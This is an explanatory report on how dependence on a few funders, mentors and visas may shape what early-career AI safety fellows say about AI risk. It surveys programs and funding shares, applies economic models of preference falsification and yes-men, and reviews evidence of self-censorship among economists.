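# How dependence on fellowships shapes what early-career researchers say about AI risk

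## What are AI safety fellowships, and how far do fellows depend on one funder?

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Many people enter it through a fellowship, a fixed-term paid research or training place that usually lasts a few months and comes with a mentor but no promise of a further post. A funder, as the term is used here, is any person, foundation, company or state whose money pays for a fellowship, directly or through the program that runs it. A handful of funders pay for much of the field. The largest is Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

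Fellows write papers, brief officials and argue in public about how dangerous AI is and how to respond. If they depend on one funder for their income and their next job, they may have a reason to adjust what they say to suit that funder, though they may not act on it. There is little direct evidence about fellows, so this section begins with what the programs offer, whom they take and where the money comes from, all of which anyone can check.

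### Three kinds of program

Nonprofits run most of the well-known fellowships. The largest, MATS, has offices in Berkeley and London. A MATS fellow spends 12 weeks on a research project, which the fellow and mentor usually work out together in the first weeks. The mentor typically works at an AI company or a safety nonprofit, and a research manager helps when the project stalls. MATS (2026) tells applicants that past fellows have submitted a research plan partway through and presented a poster at the end, and that fellows share an office, meals and housing with their cohort. About three-quarters then go on to a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

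The other nonprofit programs follow variations of this pattern. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lasts five months at a research center in Berkeley and includes a job placement service. GovAI works on AI policy rather than the AI systems themselves, and its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) presents 16 fellows who did supervised research between June and August. London has several more programs, including Pivotal and LASR Labs. Joy Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists LASR's pay as £15,000 for 13 weeks and repeats an estimate that the selective full-time programs admit between 3 and 10% of applicants.

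AI companies have begun to run their own fellowships. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, planned its pilot for 10 to 15 people, and more than 200 have taken part in the program since early 2025. Its fellows work for four months on questions that fit the company's research priorities. Anthropic says that staff pitch project ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it with their mentor. OpenAI has opened a similar pilot, which runs from September 2026 to February 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). Its fellows get a stipend, a mentor and credits for running OpenAI's models, but no access to internal systems. By the end, they must produce substantial work, such as a paper or a dataset.

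Academic fellowships mostly go to people who already have a place at a university. AI2050, a program of Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation, Schmidt Sciences, supports researchers in university posts. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, pays doctoral students and postdocs who work on existential risk from AI. For comparison, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of the field's funding last updated in January 2025, describes the US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship, which covers research of many kinds. An academic fellow who falls out with a funder usually still has a department and a supervisor, while a MATS fellow who does so may have neither.

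| Program | Length | Pay | Intake | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks, then 6–12 months for about 75% | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | about 120 per cohort; about 5% of applicants | Coefficient Giving and other donors |
| Astra | 5 months | $8,400 a month | – | Coefficient Giving has supported Constellation, which runs it |
| GovAI summer, Washington | about 3 months | – | 16 in 2026 | donors, among them the Survival and Flourishing Fund |
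| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | over 200 since early 2025; about 1.6% of applicants | Anthropic |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | nearly 5 months | monthly stipend, no sum announced | first cohort | OpenAI |
| NSF graduate fellowship | master's or doctoral study | – | about 2,000 a year; about 16% of applicants | US government |

The MATS admission rate comes from MATS's own count. Its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 2,210 completed applications and about 120 offers for the summer 2026 round. The Anthropic rate is less well supported, because Larkin takes it from a roadmap on the forum LessWrong.

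### What a fellow can lose

In this report, dependence means how much worse off a researcher would be if one funder, mentor or visa sponsor withdrew support, given the researcher's alternatives. Suppose two fellows in Berkeley have the same stipend and the same funder. One is an American who left a software job and could return to it. The other finished a master's degree abroad, has no other offer, and holds a visa through the program. The engineer has a comfortable outside option (the best post, income and right of residence available without the current supporter), while the graduate would have to go home.

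The stipend is the most obvious thing a fellow could lose, but perhaps the least important, since it runs out in a few months anyway. The extension matters more. MATS decides it on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work, in which neither side knows the other's name. An older version of MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* gave the mentor more weight, with MATS's leadership, and probably the funders, asking for the mentor's endorsement and usually deferring to it. Blind review protects fellows because a reviewer who does not know who wrote a research plan cannot punish the writer for an opinion expressed in conversation, but the mentor still can.

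A mentor's opinion can also affect a fellow's applications to later programs, because some ask for references. MATS asks applicants for two. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Strategy and Governance Stream* also asks for two and encourages applicants to include one from Constellation's network.

Fellowships also provide access to models and compute, the computer time used to run experiments on AI systems. Anthropic budgets about $15,000 a month per fellow for compute, and MATS budgets up to $16,000 a month on its technical tracks. Few people could pay that much themselves, so an empirical project may stop when the support ends.

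The largest thing fellows have at stake is probably their next job. More than 35% of past Anthropic fellows went on to work at Anthropic full-time, and Constellation expects many Astra fellows to join organizations that take part in the program. For some fellows, the right to stay in the country also depends on the fellowship. Roughly half of MATS fellows are international, and the program supports J-1 visas, a US category for exchange visitors.

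This evidence shows what fellows have at stake, which varies a good deal from one fellow to the next. It does not show that anyone has lost a reference or an extension over an opinion.

### Four ways to end up agreeing

Suppose a fellow's mentor and funder both think that AI will probably escape human control within ten years, but the fellow thinks this is unlikely and says so in a paragraph of her draft paper. If she cuts the paragraph because the decision on her extension is due next week, she is engaging in *self-censorship*, which means withholding a view or result because of what might follow from stating it.

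Suppose instead that somebody asks her at dinner and she says it looks likely to her too, though she privately doubts it. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term *preference falsification* for publicly stating a preference that differs from the one held privately, and the term extends easily to beliefs. Unlike cutting a paragraph, which leaves colleagues unaware of her view, her answer misinforms them about it.

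Or three months of conversation may actually change her mind. This is *sincere adaptation*, which means coming to believe what one's funder, mentors and colleagues believe, whether through good arguments or social pressure. She isn't hiding her views, and the change may well be justified, since fellowships exist partly to teach people.

Finally, she might have read the call for applications, decided that the program wanted someone more worried than she was, and never applied. The cohort would then agree with its funder even though no one in it had hidden or changed their views. This is *selection*, agreement that arises because people who already agree are more likely to apply, win a place or stay.

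Selection is the easiest of these to see in the programs' own documents. MATS looks for people who are "genuinely committed to alignment, security, and responsible governance" and expects them to know the standard accounts of AI risk before they arrive. Constellation wants its strategy fellows to be deeply familiar with catastrophic risks from AI. It is normal for a program to recruit people who share its aims, but one that accepts one applicant in twenty can fill every place with people who were already worried about AI. If it does, the fellows' agreement with their funder is poor evidence that any of them are hiding doubts.

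### How much of the money comes from one place?

Eleven philanthropic funders account for most of the grant money that someone in AI safety might apply for. As of August 2026, their giving to the field looked roughly like this:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1,000M |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
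| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Five smaller funders together | $19M | $30M |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 72% | 56% |

The percentages are rough. The $400 million counts only the grants that Coefficient Giving lists publicly under two of its funds, and it makes others that it does not list. Longview's $350 million for 2026 is double the increase in a running total on its website over the first half of the year. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is a guess based on the $130 million it has announced so far. Two of the smaller funders have no forecast at all. Some money is also counted twice because these organizations give to one another. For example, Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot Impact, which now makes small grants of its own, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sends some of its grants through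 the platform Manifund. The billion dollars expected from Coefficient Giving in 2026 is about what it gave to all causes in 2025, including global health and farm animals, so either its AI giving is growing extremely fast or the forecast includes some other spending.

Errors in the smaller numbers do not change the overall picture much. Coefficient Giving's 2025 share rises to 75% if we exclude three of the smaller funders (the Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund) on the grounds that they only pass on other people's money. It falls to 56% if every other funder gave twice what the table shows.

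An error in the $400 million figure for 2025 would change Coefficient Giving's share. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, published soon after the funder took its current name, counted a little over $205 million from Coefficient Giving since January 2024 under the heading "navigating transformative AI". (Transformer is a news outlet whose main funder is also Coefficient Giving.) That total covers the better part of two years, so it is hard to reconcile with $400 million in 2025 alone. The narrower heading may explain some of the gap, and grants that were added late to the public list may explain more. If the true figure for 2025 were $150 million, the share would be about half.

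*Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a 2026 newsletter article, estimates that Coefficient Giving has provided 30 to 40% of all tracked funding since 2017, based on $336 million in grants. This estimate is much lower for two reasons. First, the $336 million also appears in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, whose data stop at the end of 2024, so the estimate leaves out 2025, when Coefficient Giving may have given more to AI safety than in all the earlier years combined. Second, the denominator, "all tracked funding from any source", can include government programs, one-off cryptocurrency donations and companies' spending on their own safety teams.

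Open Philanthropy's share of AI safety funding in 2024 depends on which funders are counted. A table beneath *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists $63.6 million from Open Philanthropy, $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. Open Philanthropy gave 79% of that total. Its share falls to 56% if the total also includes the roughly $32 million a year that the same survey estimates four AI companies were spending on safety.

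The 30 to 40% figure may be unreliable. The newsletter does not set out its total, and elsewhere it gives the same $336 million as the funder's spending on all causes since 2011. The survey puts that spending at about $2.8 billion.

Which share matters to a fellow depends on where the fellow is willing to work. A researcher who wants to criticize Anthropic from outside can't draw on Anthropic's safety budget, so the relevant number is something like the 72%. For a fellow who would happily join a company, Coefficient Giving is one large payer among several. Company pay is also better. Anthropic's weekly stipend comes to about $16,700 a month, over two and a half times what MATS pays in cash, though MATS also provides room and board.

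### Could anyone else step in?

A funder's share of a field's money is only a rough measure of how much its grantees depend on it. A more direct test is whether another funder could become an organization's majority funder if the main one left. Grantees of a funder that provides 70% of the money are fairly safe if the funders providing the other 30% are able and willing to replace its grants, while a funder that provides 40% can determine whether an organization survives if all the others make only small grants.

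Ryan Kidd, answering for MATS in a fundraising thread, calls it "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" and puts the cost of each additional fellow at $40,800. At that rate, two cohorts of 120 would cost about $10 million a year, ignoring fixed costs. The Long-Term Future Fund gave about $3 million in all of 2025 and Manifund about $6 million, so neither could have covered this. The Survival and Flourishing Fund could have, but it would have needed more than a quarter of its giving to do so. Longview could have managed it more easily, if its donors agreed. So on 2025 figures, MATS had perhaps two or three funders that could have replaced Coefficient Giving, and each would have had to cut other grants. The problem looks much smaller on the 2026 forecasts, since Longview and the OpenAI Foundation would each have hundreds of millions to give. This comparison of budgets doesn't show whether any of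 these funders would choose to support MATS.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley whose staff mentor many fellows, shows how uneven such income can be. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Redwood has received about $25 million in grants from Open Philanthropy, and its revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The drop may only reflect the end of a grant cycle, and Redwood kept working from its reserves. But it received almost no new contributions that year, so no second funder filled the gap.

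Smaller funders matter most when a group is starting out. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* reports that $143,000 from four individuals in 2023 got the research group Timaeus started. Timaeus later merged into a larger organization, Resolution, and Coefficient Giving provided the $160 million to operate at that size.

In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures make up a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy, and it asks other donors to correct its blind spots. It adds that many of its top grantees want no more than a minority of their money to come from any single source, which suggests they think a major funder would be hard to replace.

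### The funder a fellow never meets

A MATS fellow gets a stipend from MATS and may never speak to anyone at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), yet that one funder may also support the fellow's mentor and the places the fellow hopes to work next. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3.4 million in grants to MATS in June 2024, with another $2.3 million for the research costs of the winter 2024–25 cohort. The fellow might have a mentor at Redwood and hope for a job at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, with the think tank RAND as second choice. Coefficient Giving names all three among its grantees. If neither job works out, the fellow might try another program such as ERA in Cambridge, to which Open Philanthropy gave $2.3 million for its 2025 fellowships.

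Fellows at Constellation are closer to the funder. In 2023, Open Philanthropy granted Constellation $3 million for an office shared by people from about 20 organizations, including some Open Philanthropy staff. Good Ventures lists a later grant of $3.2 million for general support. Of the 34 strategy and governance mentors listed by Constellation's Astra fellowship, 13 work at Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy is now called, so a fellow in that stream may be supervised by one of the funder's employees. Constellation also helps run the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, and OpenAI's fellows can have desks in its building.

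A shared funder can affect what a fellow says only if an opinion voiced at lunch or in a blog post could reach someone who decides on grants or jobs, and only if that person would mind. Coefficient Giving funds these programs as a whole and has little reason to follow what any one fellow thinks. But the field is small. Kidd notes that former MATS staff relaunched Astra and that others manage Anthropic's outside safety partnerships. Fellows can reasonably expect that people at their next employer will know people at their last one. The shared funding is documented, but the claim that fellows trim their opinions because of it is so far an inference.

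### Money from the AI companies

Money from the AI industry accounts for much of the fall in Coefficient Giving's expected share, from 72% to 56%. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026, about 14% of the expected total. More may come from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who pledged in January 2026 to give away 80% of their wealth, which *Who Funds the Watchdogs* valued at up to $37.8 billion. That estimate predates the company's stock market listing in November and is probably far too low now. The pledges are not legally binding and don't specify recipients, so no one knows how much will reach fellowships.

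The new funders improve the situation by the replacement test, because a program that loses one large funder could turn to another, and so could a fellow whose views displease one. But the new funders share an interest that a foundation funded by Facebook wealth does not obviously have. The OpenAI Foundation's wealth is mostly OpenAI stock, so a fellow who concludes that OpenAI should stop training larger models is arguing for something that would shrink the foundation's endowment.

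The older funders also have ties to Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has worked at Anthropic since January 2025 and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that his job or marriage had influenced any grant.

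MATS tells applicants that, as a nonprofit funded by philanthropy, it has no financial stake in the AI industry. If it took a large grant from the OpenAI Foundation, it would still be funded by philanthropy, but part of its budget would depend on OpenAI's value.

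## Why would dependence change what a researcher says?

A fellow who hopes for an extension has a reason to please her mentor, but many people with reasons to keep quiet still say what they think. Economists have modeled when people do this, mostly for voters, employees and policy advisers. None of the models was designed for fellowships, so applying them to fellows takes some inference and, in places, invented numbers.

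### Three payoffs

In *Chameleon voters and public choice*, Kuran (1987) imagined a society that votes in the open while pressure groups compete for support. People choose which policy to advocate by weighing what they would choose in a secret ballot, the social pressure on them and the value they place on their own integrity. They misstate their preference whenever they would gain more than they lose, so a policy that few people want can win strong public support.

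Kuran's 1995 book, *Private Truths, Public Lies*, distinguishes three payoffs: intrinsic utility, which a person gets from the outcome itself; expressive utility, the satisfaction of saying what she really thinks; and reputational utility, which comes from how others treat her for what she said. Rasmusen's (1996) review of the book illustrates them on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose a person wants the outcome to be 30 and would feel most honest saying 30, but other people would reward her most for saying 70. She says 30 if she cares little about her reputation and 70 if she cares about nothing else, and most people would choose a number in between. A fellow who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, among colleagues who put it at 30%, might say 15%.

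*Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) left intrinsic utility out of its formal model, on the grounds that one citizen among millions has almost no effect on who governs. Rasmusen points out that this reasoning fails in small groups, where a single speech may decide the outcome. AI safety is a small group, and a fellow may have written the only paper on her question, which gives her more reason to speak than an ordinary voter has. But it may not make her more honest, because someone who wants to influence a decision may exaggerate her position or play it down, whichever she thinks will work.

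### When is it worth speaking?

Most of this fits into a rule simple enough to apply to one person. A fellow speaks if

V > p × L

where V is the value to her of speaking, p is the chance she sees of someone punishing her for it, and L is the gap between her present path and her outside option. V includes both the satisfaction of honesty and any good she expects to do. L is her dependence, expressed in money.

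Suppose she has found a flaw in her mentor's best-known paper and would give up $1,500 to say so in public. She thinks there is a 5% chance he would respond by withholding his endorsement, and she would then lose a six-month extension worth $38,400 at the $6,400 a month that MATS pays. If she is a citizen who could earn $26,400 from temporary work in those six months, her net loss L is $12,000. Her expected loss, p × L, is $600, which is less than $1,500, so she speaks.

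Now suppose her visa depends on the program. Without the extension, she would have to go home, where she would earn $8,400. Moving would cost her $5,000, and she would lose the chance to stay in the country, which she values at $25,000. This raises L to $60,000 and p × L to $3,000, so she keeps quiet, even though her mentor is no more vindictive and she is just as sure about the flaw. As a citizen, she would have spoken if she thought the risk was below 12.5%, but with her visa at stake, it would have to be below 2.5%.

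The p in this rule is the fellow's own estimate. Her mentor might be delighted by the criticism, but if she guesses 5% she will stay silent and never learn that she guessed wrong. A program could therefore have a chilling effect (self-censorship across a whole group) even if no fellow had ever lost anything by speaking. A program where everyone spoke freely and nobody minded would also have no cases of punished fellows, so the absence of cases is weak evidence either way.

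The rule has no separate term for rewards, although a fellow may get job offers for refuting a famous paper. For an engineer who could return to a well-paid software job, L may even be negative. The engineer may still not speak candidly, because people also conform when they have no job to lose. The psychologist Solomon Asch asked subjects which lines were the same length, after his confederates had all given an obviously wrong answer. According to Rasmusen, 32% of the subjects gave the wrong answer too. Fellows would presumably still conform somewhat even if they were all financially secure.

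### How silence feeds on itself

A fellow's estimate of p probably depends on how many others have already said the same thing. Kuran's 1989 model relies on this kind of dependence to explain why revolutions such as Iran's in 1979 surprised even their leaders.

Citizens in the model side publicly with either the government or the opposition. Each camp rewards its supporters, and the larger it is, the more it can offer them. A citizen's private position x runs from 0 (the government's program) to 1 (the opposition's). If she expects a share S of the public to back the opposition, she backs it herself when

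F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reward for siding with the opposition, f is the reward for siding with the government, and N is the satisfaction she gets from integrity, which grows as her public position gets closer to her private one. She can estimate S only from what other people say in public, and they are making the same calculation.

In one of Kuran's worked cases, a fifth of the population privately wants the opposition's entire program, but nobody says so. Because everyone expects the opposition to have no public support, nobody joins it, which confirms the expectation. If people came to expect that more than 15% would join, the most committed would switch first and the slightly less committed would follow, until everyone had joined.

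A small change in one fellow's caution can silence a whole cohort. Suppose ten fellows privately doubt a claim that their program treats as settled. One will say so unprompted, another will speak once one person has, a third once two people have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the first fellow were slightly more cautious, perhaps because she is on a visa, and also waited for one other person, nobody would speak. The fellows' private opinions would be the same, and nine of the ten would be as willing to speak as before, but a visitor would think the group believed the claim.

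Real cohorts are probably less brittle than Kuran's model implies. He assumes that taking a position between the camps earns no reputational reward, so everybody joins one side. But a fellow can hedge, change the subject, or confide in friends, and a doubt shared among friends is harder to suppress than one that each person thinks is hers alone.

In *Preference Falsification in the Economics Profession*, Davis (2004) applied Kuran's idea to a research field. A survey of economists indicated that most privately thought their discipline too scholastic, with too much weight on mathematical models and statistical significance and too little on public debate. Davis suggests that many economists may hide this view professionally. Unpopular habits can also persist in a field for other reasons, such as journals and hiring committees being slow to change.

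A person who hides an opinion usually has to hide her reasons for it too. In his 1995 book, Kuran calls this *knowledge falsification*, misrepresenting what one knows because of social pressure. A fellow who pretends to find a scenario of AI takeover convincing can't keep mentioning the step she thinks fails. She will cite the papers that support the scenario and leave out the experiment that bothered her. Her colleagues then hear neither her opinion nor the evidence for it, and some of them may come to believe the scenario for reasons she knows are bad.

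Kuran argues that over time this can turn pretense into sincere belief, because the young learn only what their elders felt safe to say. In a fellowship program, this can happen from one cohort to the next. If the summer fellows keep an objection to themselves, the winter fellows may never hear it and may sincerely agree with their mentors.

### A mentor with an opinion

The pressure in Kuran's model comes from a crowd, whereas a fellow may worry mainly about the one person who writes her reference. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, shows why workers conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm evaluates them subjectively. This conformity results from the firm's attempt to make people work hard, so it can occur even if the supervisor isn't vain.

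*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes the basic mechanism. A boss wants to know some quantity and has a rough estimate of it. An employee can produce a better one with effort, but nobody will ever learn the true value. The boss can therefore check whether the employee worked hard only by seeing how close the employee's answer is to the boss's own. An employee who realizes this has an incentive to find out what the boss thinks.

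Suppose a mentor guesses that a safety technique removes 60% of a model's bad behavior, and the fellow's experiment gives 20%. Her experiment is typically off by 10 percentage points and his guess by 20. She knows his view only from remarks in meetings, so her reading of it is off by another 10. If she wants to estimate the truth, she should combine both numbers, giving more weight to the more reliable one, and report about 27%. If she wants to match what he probably thinks, she should report about 53%. The mentor would then mistake a number based mostly on his own guess for confirmation of it.

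This pressure weakens when the truth will come out before the decision on a fellow's extension. If another team will rerun the experiment next month, a fellow who reports 53% is taking a serious risk, but nobody can check her forecast about AI in 2035 before that decision. If Prendergast's mechanism operates in fellowships, fellows should echo their mentors more on forecasts and strategy than on experimental results.

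The double-blind review that MATS uses for extensions removes part of the incentive to agree with the mentor, since the reviewer may not share the mentor's opinions. But the reviewer has opinions too, and a fellow who can't guess who will read her plan may tailor it to what most people in the field believe. Overcoming Bias notes the same problem among employees whose boss compares their answers.

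Economists also disagree about how unavoidable the yes-man problem is. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive contracts so that their workers stay honest. A fixed stipend resembles that solution, but the prospect of an extension and a reference restores the incentive. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) reply in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that a well-designed contract can get both effort and honesty. A mentor's informal judgment of a fellow is very different from such a contract.

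An Overcoming Bias post argues that a boss who wanted an independent estimate would hide his own until his subordinates had submitted their work, yet bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. The post suggests that this is because a boss's superiors judge him by whether his subordinates agree with him. Mentors in AI safety have a more innocent reason for revealing their opinions, since most have already published them. A commenter on the post doubted that yes-men were common, having worked in places where disagreeing with management was more fashionable. Some research groups are surely like that, and a fellow in one might overstate her disagreements to look clever.

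### An honest adviser who wants to be believed

So far the fellow has been protecting her own position, but *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) shows that an adviser with no job at risk may shade her advice even if she wants exactly what her listener wants. It is enough that she wants him to believe her next time.

Applied to a fellowship, the model works roughly like this. A mentor wants to know whether some danger from AI is large or small, and at first he thinks the two are equally likely. The fellow has studied it and has a three-in-four chance of being right. He is 80% confident that she is honest, and he thinks that if she isn't, she wants a job at an AI company and will call the danger small whatever she found. Later he learns the truth about the danger and revises his opinion of her.

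If she calls the danger small, his confidence in her honesty falls from 80% to 50% when she is wrong, and to 75% even when she is right. When the danger is small, an honest fellow says so only three-quarters of the time, while a biased one always does. The chance that she is honest and says "small" is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, the chance that she is biased and says it is 0.2, and 0.6 is 75% of the total. If she calls the danger large, his confidence rises to 100% even when she is wrong, because a biased fellow would never say that.

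An honest fellow who believes the danger is small has a reason to call it large, because she may have something more important to tell her mentor next month and want him to listen. Morris proves that if the later question matters enough compared with the present one, the mentor learns nothing from the present conversation, because he realizes that even an honest fellow would be tempted to say "large".

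This complete breakdown is certain only when the present question is relatively unimportant, so fellows could shade their views on minor matters and still speak up on major ones. Concern for reputation also does some good, because a biased adviser may sometimes tell the truth to look honest, and the listener learns whom to trust. Morris finds that a long career has a mixed effect, since an adviser with many years ahead of her can build a good name by telling the truth, but can also bear the harm of an early lie that builds it faster.

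The result depends on the mentor suspecting bias in one direction. If the mentor worried about alarmists instead, "large" would be the answer that hurts the fellow. Which suspicion is more common among mentors and funders is a separate question. If the mentor worries equally about both kinds of bias, an honest fellow can answer a yes-or-no question truthfully. On questions with a range of answers, Morris expects people to cluster in the middle.

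A fellow with a replicable result isn't asking anyone to trust her, and in Morris's model such evidence solves the problem as long as she can prove afterwards what she saw. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, shows that it may not if the listener can't tell whether she had any evidence to report. Suppose that a fifth of honest fellows would get a result showing that the danger is small, compared with half of biased fellows, who look harder for one. A mentor who sees such a result will lower his confidence that the fellow is honest from 80% to 62%, even though he accepts that the result is genuine. She can avoid this by never writing it up. If she had publicly committed beforehand to publishing whatever she found, the result would no longer count against her in this way. Orzach finds that with such a commitment everyone will disclose, provided they care enough about their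 reputations.

### Who enters, and who is heard

A cohort can also have few dissenters because few joined. Imagine 2,000 potential applicants to a program, 600 of whom (30%) disagree with its usual view of AI risk. People who share the view have a 10% chance of becoming fellows. Dissenters have a 5% chance, because they are less likely to apply or less likely to be accepted if they do. The cohort then has 140 fellows who agree and 30 (17.6%) who don't. If half of the dissenters keep quiet, an outsider hears dissent from 15 of the 170 fellows, or 8.8%.

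In this example, selection alone lowers the share of fellows who voice dissent from 30% to 17.6%, and silence alone lowers it to 15%. An outsider who heard dissent from about one fellow in six therefore couldn't tell which was the cause. The cause matters because letting fellows speak anonymously would help dissenters who stay silent but do nothing about the people who never applied.

Fear of speaking can also affect who applies for a fellowship and who stays, and this effect then appears in the figures as selection. Someone who expects to have to hide her views for a year may decide not to apply, and someone who has hidden them for three months may turn down an extension.

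### The cost to fellows who mean what they say

Self-censorship also harms fellows who agree with their funder. Suppose that fellows who believe the risk from AI is high say so 95% of the time, and that independent fellows who don't believe it still say so 5% of the time, through carelessness or politeness. An independent fellow is then 19 times as likely to say "the risk is high" if she believes it as if she doesn't (0.95 / 0.05). This number, called the likelihood ratio, measures how far her statement should move a listener. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that she believed it should now be 95% sure that she does.

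If dependence leads 45% of the non-believers to say that the risk is high, the ratio falls to about 2.1 (0.95 / 0.45), and the same listener should be only 68% sure. The believer still says what she thinks, but her statement is now weak evidence. It would take about four such statements to persuade the listener as much as one from an independent fellow, assuming the four fellows reached their answers separately, which may not be true if they share a mentor and an office.

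Dissent keeps much more of its value as evidence than agreement does. A dependent fellow who says that the risk is *not* high is 11 times as likely to be a non-believer as a believer (0.55 / 0.05), compared with 19 times if she were independent. One open dissenter may therefore be stronger evidence of what fellows think than several who agree. The same arithmetic would apply in reverse if a program's funder preferred to hear that the risk was low.

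### What if the mentors are right?

Fellows may agree with their mentors because the mentors have good arguments. Most fellows arrive after a few months of reading and spend the program talking to people who have worked on the subject for years, so we should expect them to change their minds about some things. Rasmusen makes a related criticism of Kuran's book, that it has little room for people who conform out of trust. For example, a group at a Korean restaurant may let one person choose all the dishes because that person knows the food, without anyone hiding a preference.

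But people can also sincerely change their minds without hearing a good argument. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou models people whose hopes and fears about the future affect how they interpret and remember evidence. He finds that denial of bad news is contagious when one person's denial makes things worse for others. A team that has spent two years on a method might persuade itself in this way that the method works, and a new fellow might come to believe it too without feeling pressured.

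These explanations can look identical during the fellowship. They should come apart once the fellow has a permanent post, a second funder or a secure right to stay in the country:

| Why the fellow agrees | Her private view during the fellowship | What to expect once dependence ends |
|---|---|---|
| Self-censorship or preference falsification | She disagrees, or has doubts | Her public statements move toward her private view |
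| Good arguments | The arguments have persuaded her | No change until new evidence or arguments appear |
| Social pressure that changed her mind | She agrees | A slow drift, perhaps toward the views of her new colleagues |
| Selection | She agreed before she applied | No change |

The test is harder to interpret in practice than in the table. A former fellow who takes a job at Anthropic now depends on an employer instead of a fellowship, and one who stays in the field may still need references from the same people. Former fellows may also misremember their earlier views, or claim doubts they never had after those doubts become respectable. And AI changes so quickly that almost everyone's view of the risk may shift within a year or two. To tell whether the end of dependence changed what former fellows say, a researcher would need to compare them with similar people who had been independent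 all along.

Knowledge falsification would be even harder to catch. A fellow might be persuaded by arguments that an earlier cohort knew were flawed but didn't criticize. She would keep her opinion after moving to a permanent post, at least until somebody told her about the flaws, so this test would not distinguish her from someone persuaded by good arguments.

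## Do academics with insecure funding or posts censor themselves?

An ideal test of whether dependence changes what researchers write would compare dependent and independent researchers before and after a powerful funder made its wishes known. The US government made this comparison possible for economists in early 2025. In January, the Trump administration began screening federal research grants for work on subjects such as diversity. In February, journalists reported that agencies including the National Science Foundation (NSF) were searching grant documents for flagged words. The New York Times compiled a list of 197 of them, including "women", "diversity" and "climate crisis". The list was unofficial, and using one of the words did not automatically lead to the loss of a grant. But the press treated it as a list of banned words, and by January 2026 the NSF had reportedly canceled or suspended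 1,996 grants.

### What economists stopped writing

Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026), in *Science under Threat?*, looked for self-censorship in 28,081 economics working papers released between January 2020 and June 2026. Economists post working papers before journals review them, so the release dates are close to the time of writing and no journal editor has changed the text. The government does not directly control the contents, even when it funded the research.

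The three economists ranked US universities by the federally funded share of their research spending, and counted a paper as dependent if at least half of its authors worked at universities above the median. This gave them 7,621 dependent papers and 7,401 less dependent ones, with 2,943 British papers as a second comparison. Many flagged words have unrelated meanings in economics, where "equity" often means a company's shares and a "race" can be a contest between firms, so they had a language model check whether each abstract used a flagged word to refer to gender, race or the environment. About one in eight US papers did.

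Before 2025, the share of papers using flagged words in these contexts moved similarly in the two US groups. Afterward, it fell by 2.5 percentage points among dependent papers relative to less dependent ones. A simpler comparison, which pools the years before the change and the years after it, gives a drop of 2.7 points, or roughly a fifth of such papers. The first estimate is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5% level (p = 0.052), and the second is significant (p = 0.025). The share among less dependent US papers did not change relative to British ones, which suggests that the gap arose because researchers at dependent universities used the words less.

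Only 17.7% of the US papers acknowledge support from any federal agency. Without those papers, the drop is still 2.2 points, but it is no longer significant even at the 10% level. If this smaller drop is real, some economists avoided flagged words even in papers where they had no federal grant at stake, which would be a chilling effect.

The drop was also larger at universities where federal money made up a larger *share* of the research budget. The total amount of federal money did not have this effect when Rohner and colleagues included both measures in the same analysis. This fits the idea of dependence as a lack of alternatives, since a university with plenty of other income can better afford to lose federal grants.

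University administrators may have passed the pressure on to their staff. Rohner and colleagues' result barely changed when they accounted for a public record of universities closing diversity offices or removing diversity language from their websites, but that record omits private requests. The American Association of University Professors reports in *New Report Reveals Stark Concerns About Academic Freedom at Yale* that a fifth of 177 Yale faculty members said an administrator had asked them to change language in their courses, research or website, and that noncitizens felt especially at risk. An economist who rewrites an abstract at a dean's request is responding to her employer, who may be worried about the funder.

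### Where the result is weaker

The evidence is less firm for individual economists. When Rohner and colleagues classify each author by her own university before 2025 and follow her over time, the drop is only 1.2 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22). It returns to 2.7 points when they classify each paper by where most of its authors work, which means that the same economist used fewer flagged words when she wrote with a team mostly from dependent universities.

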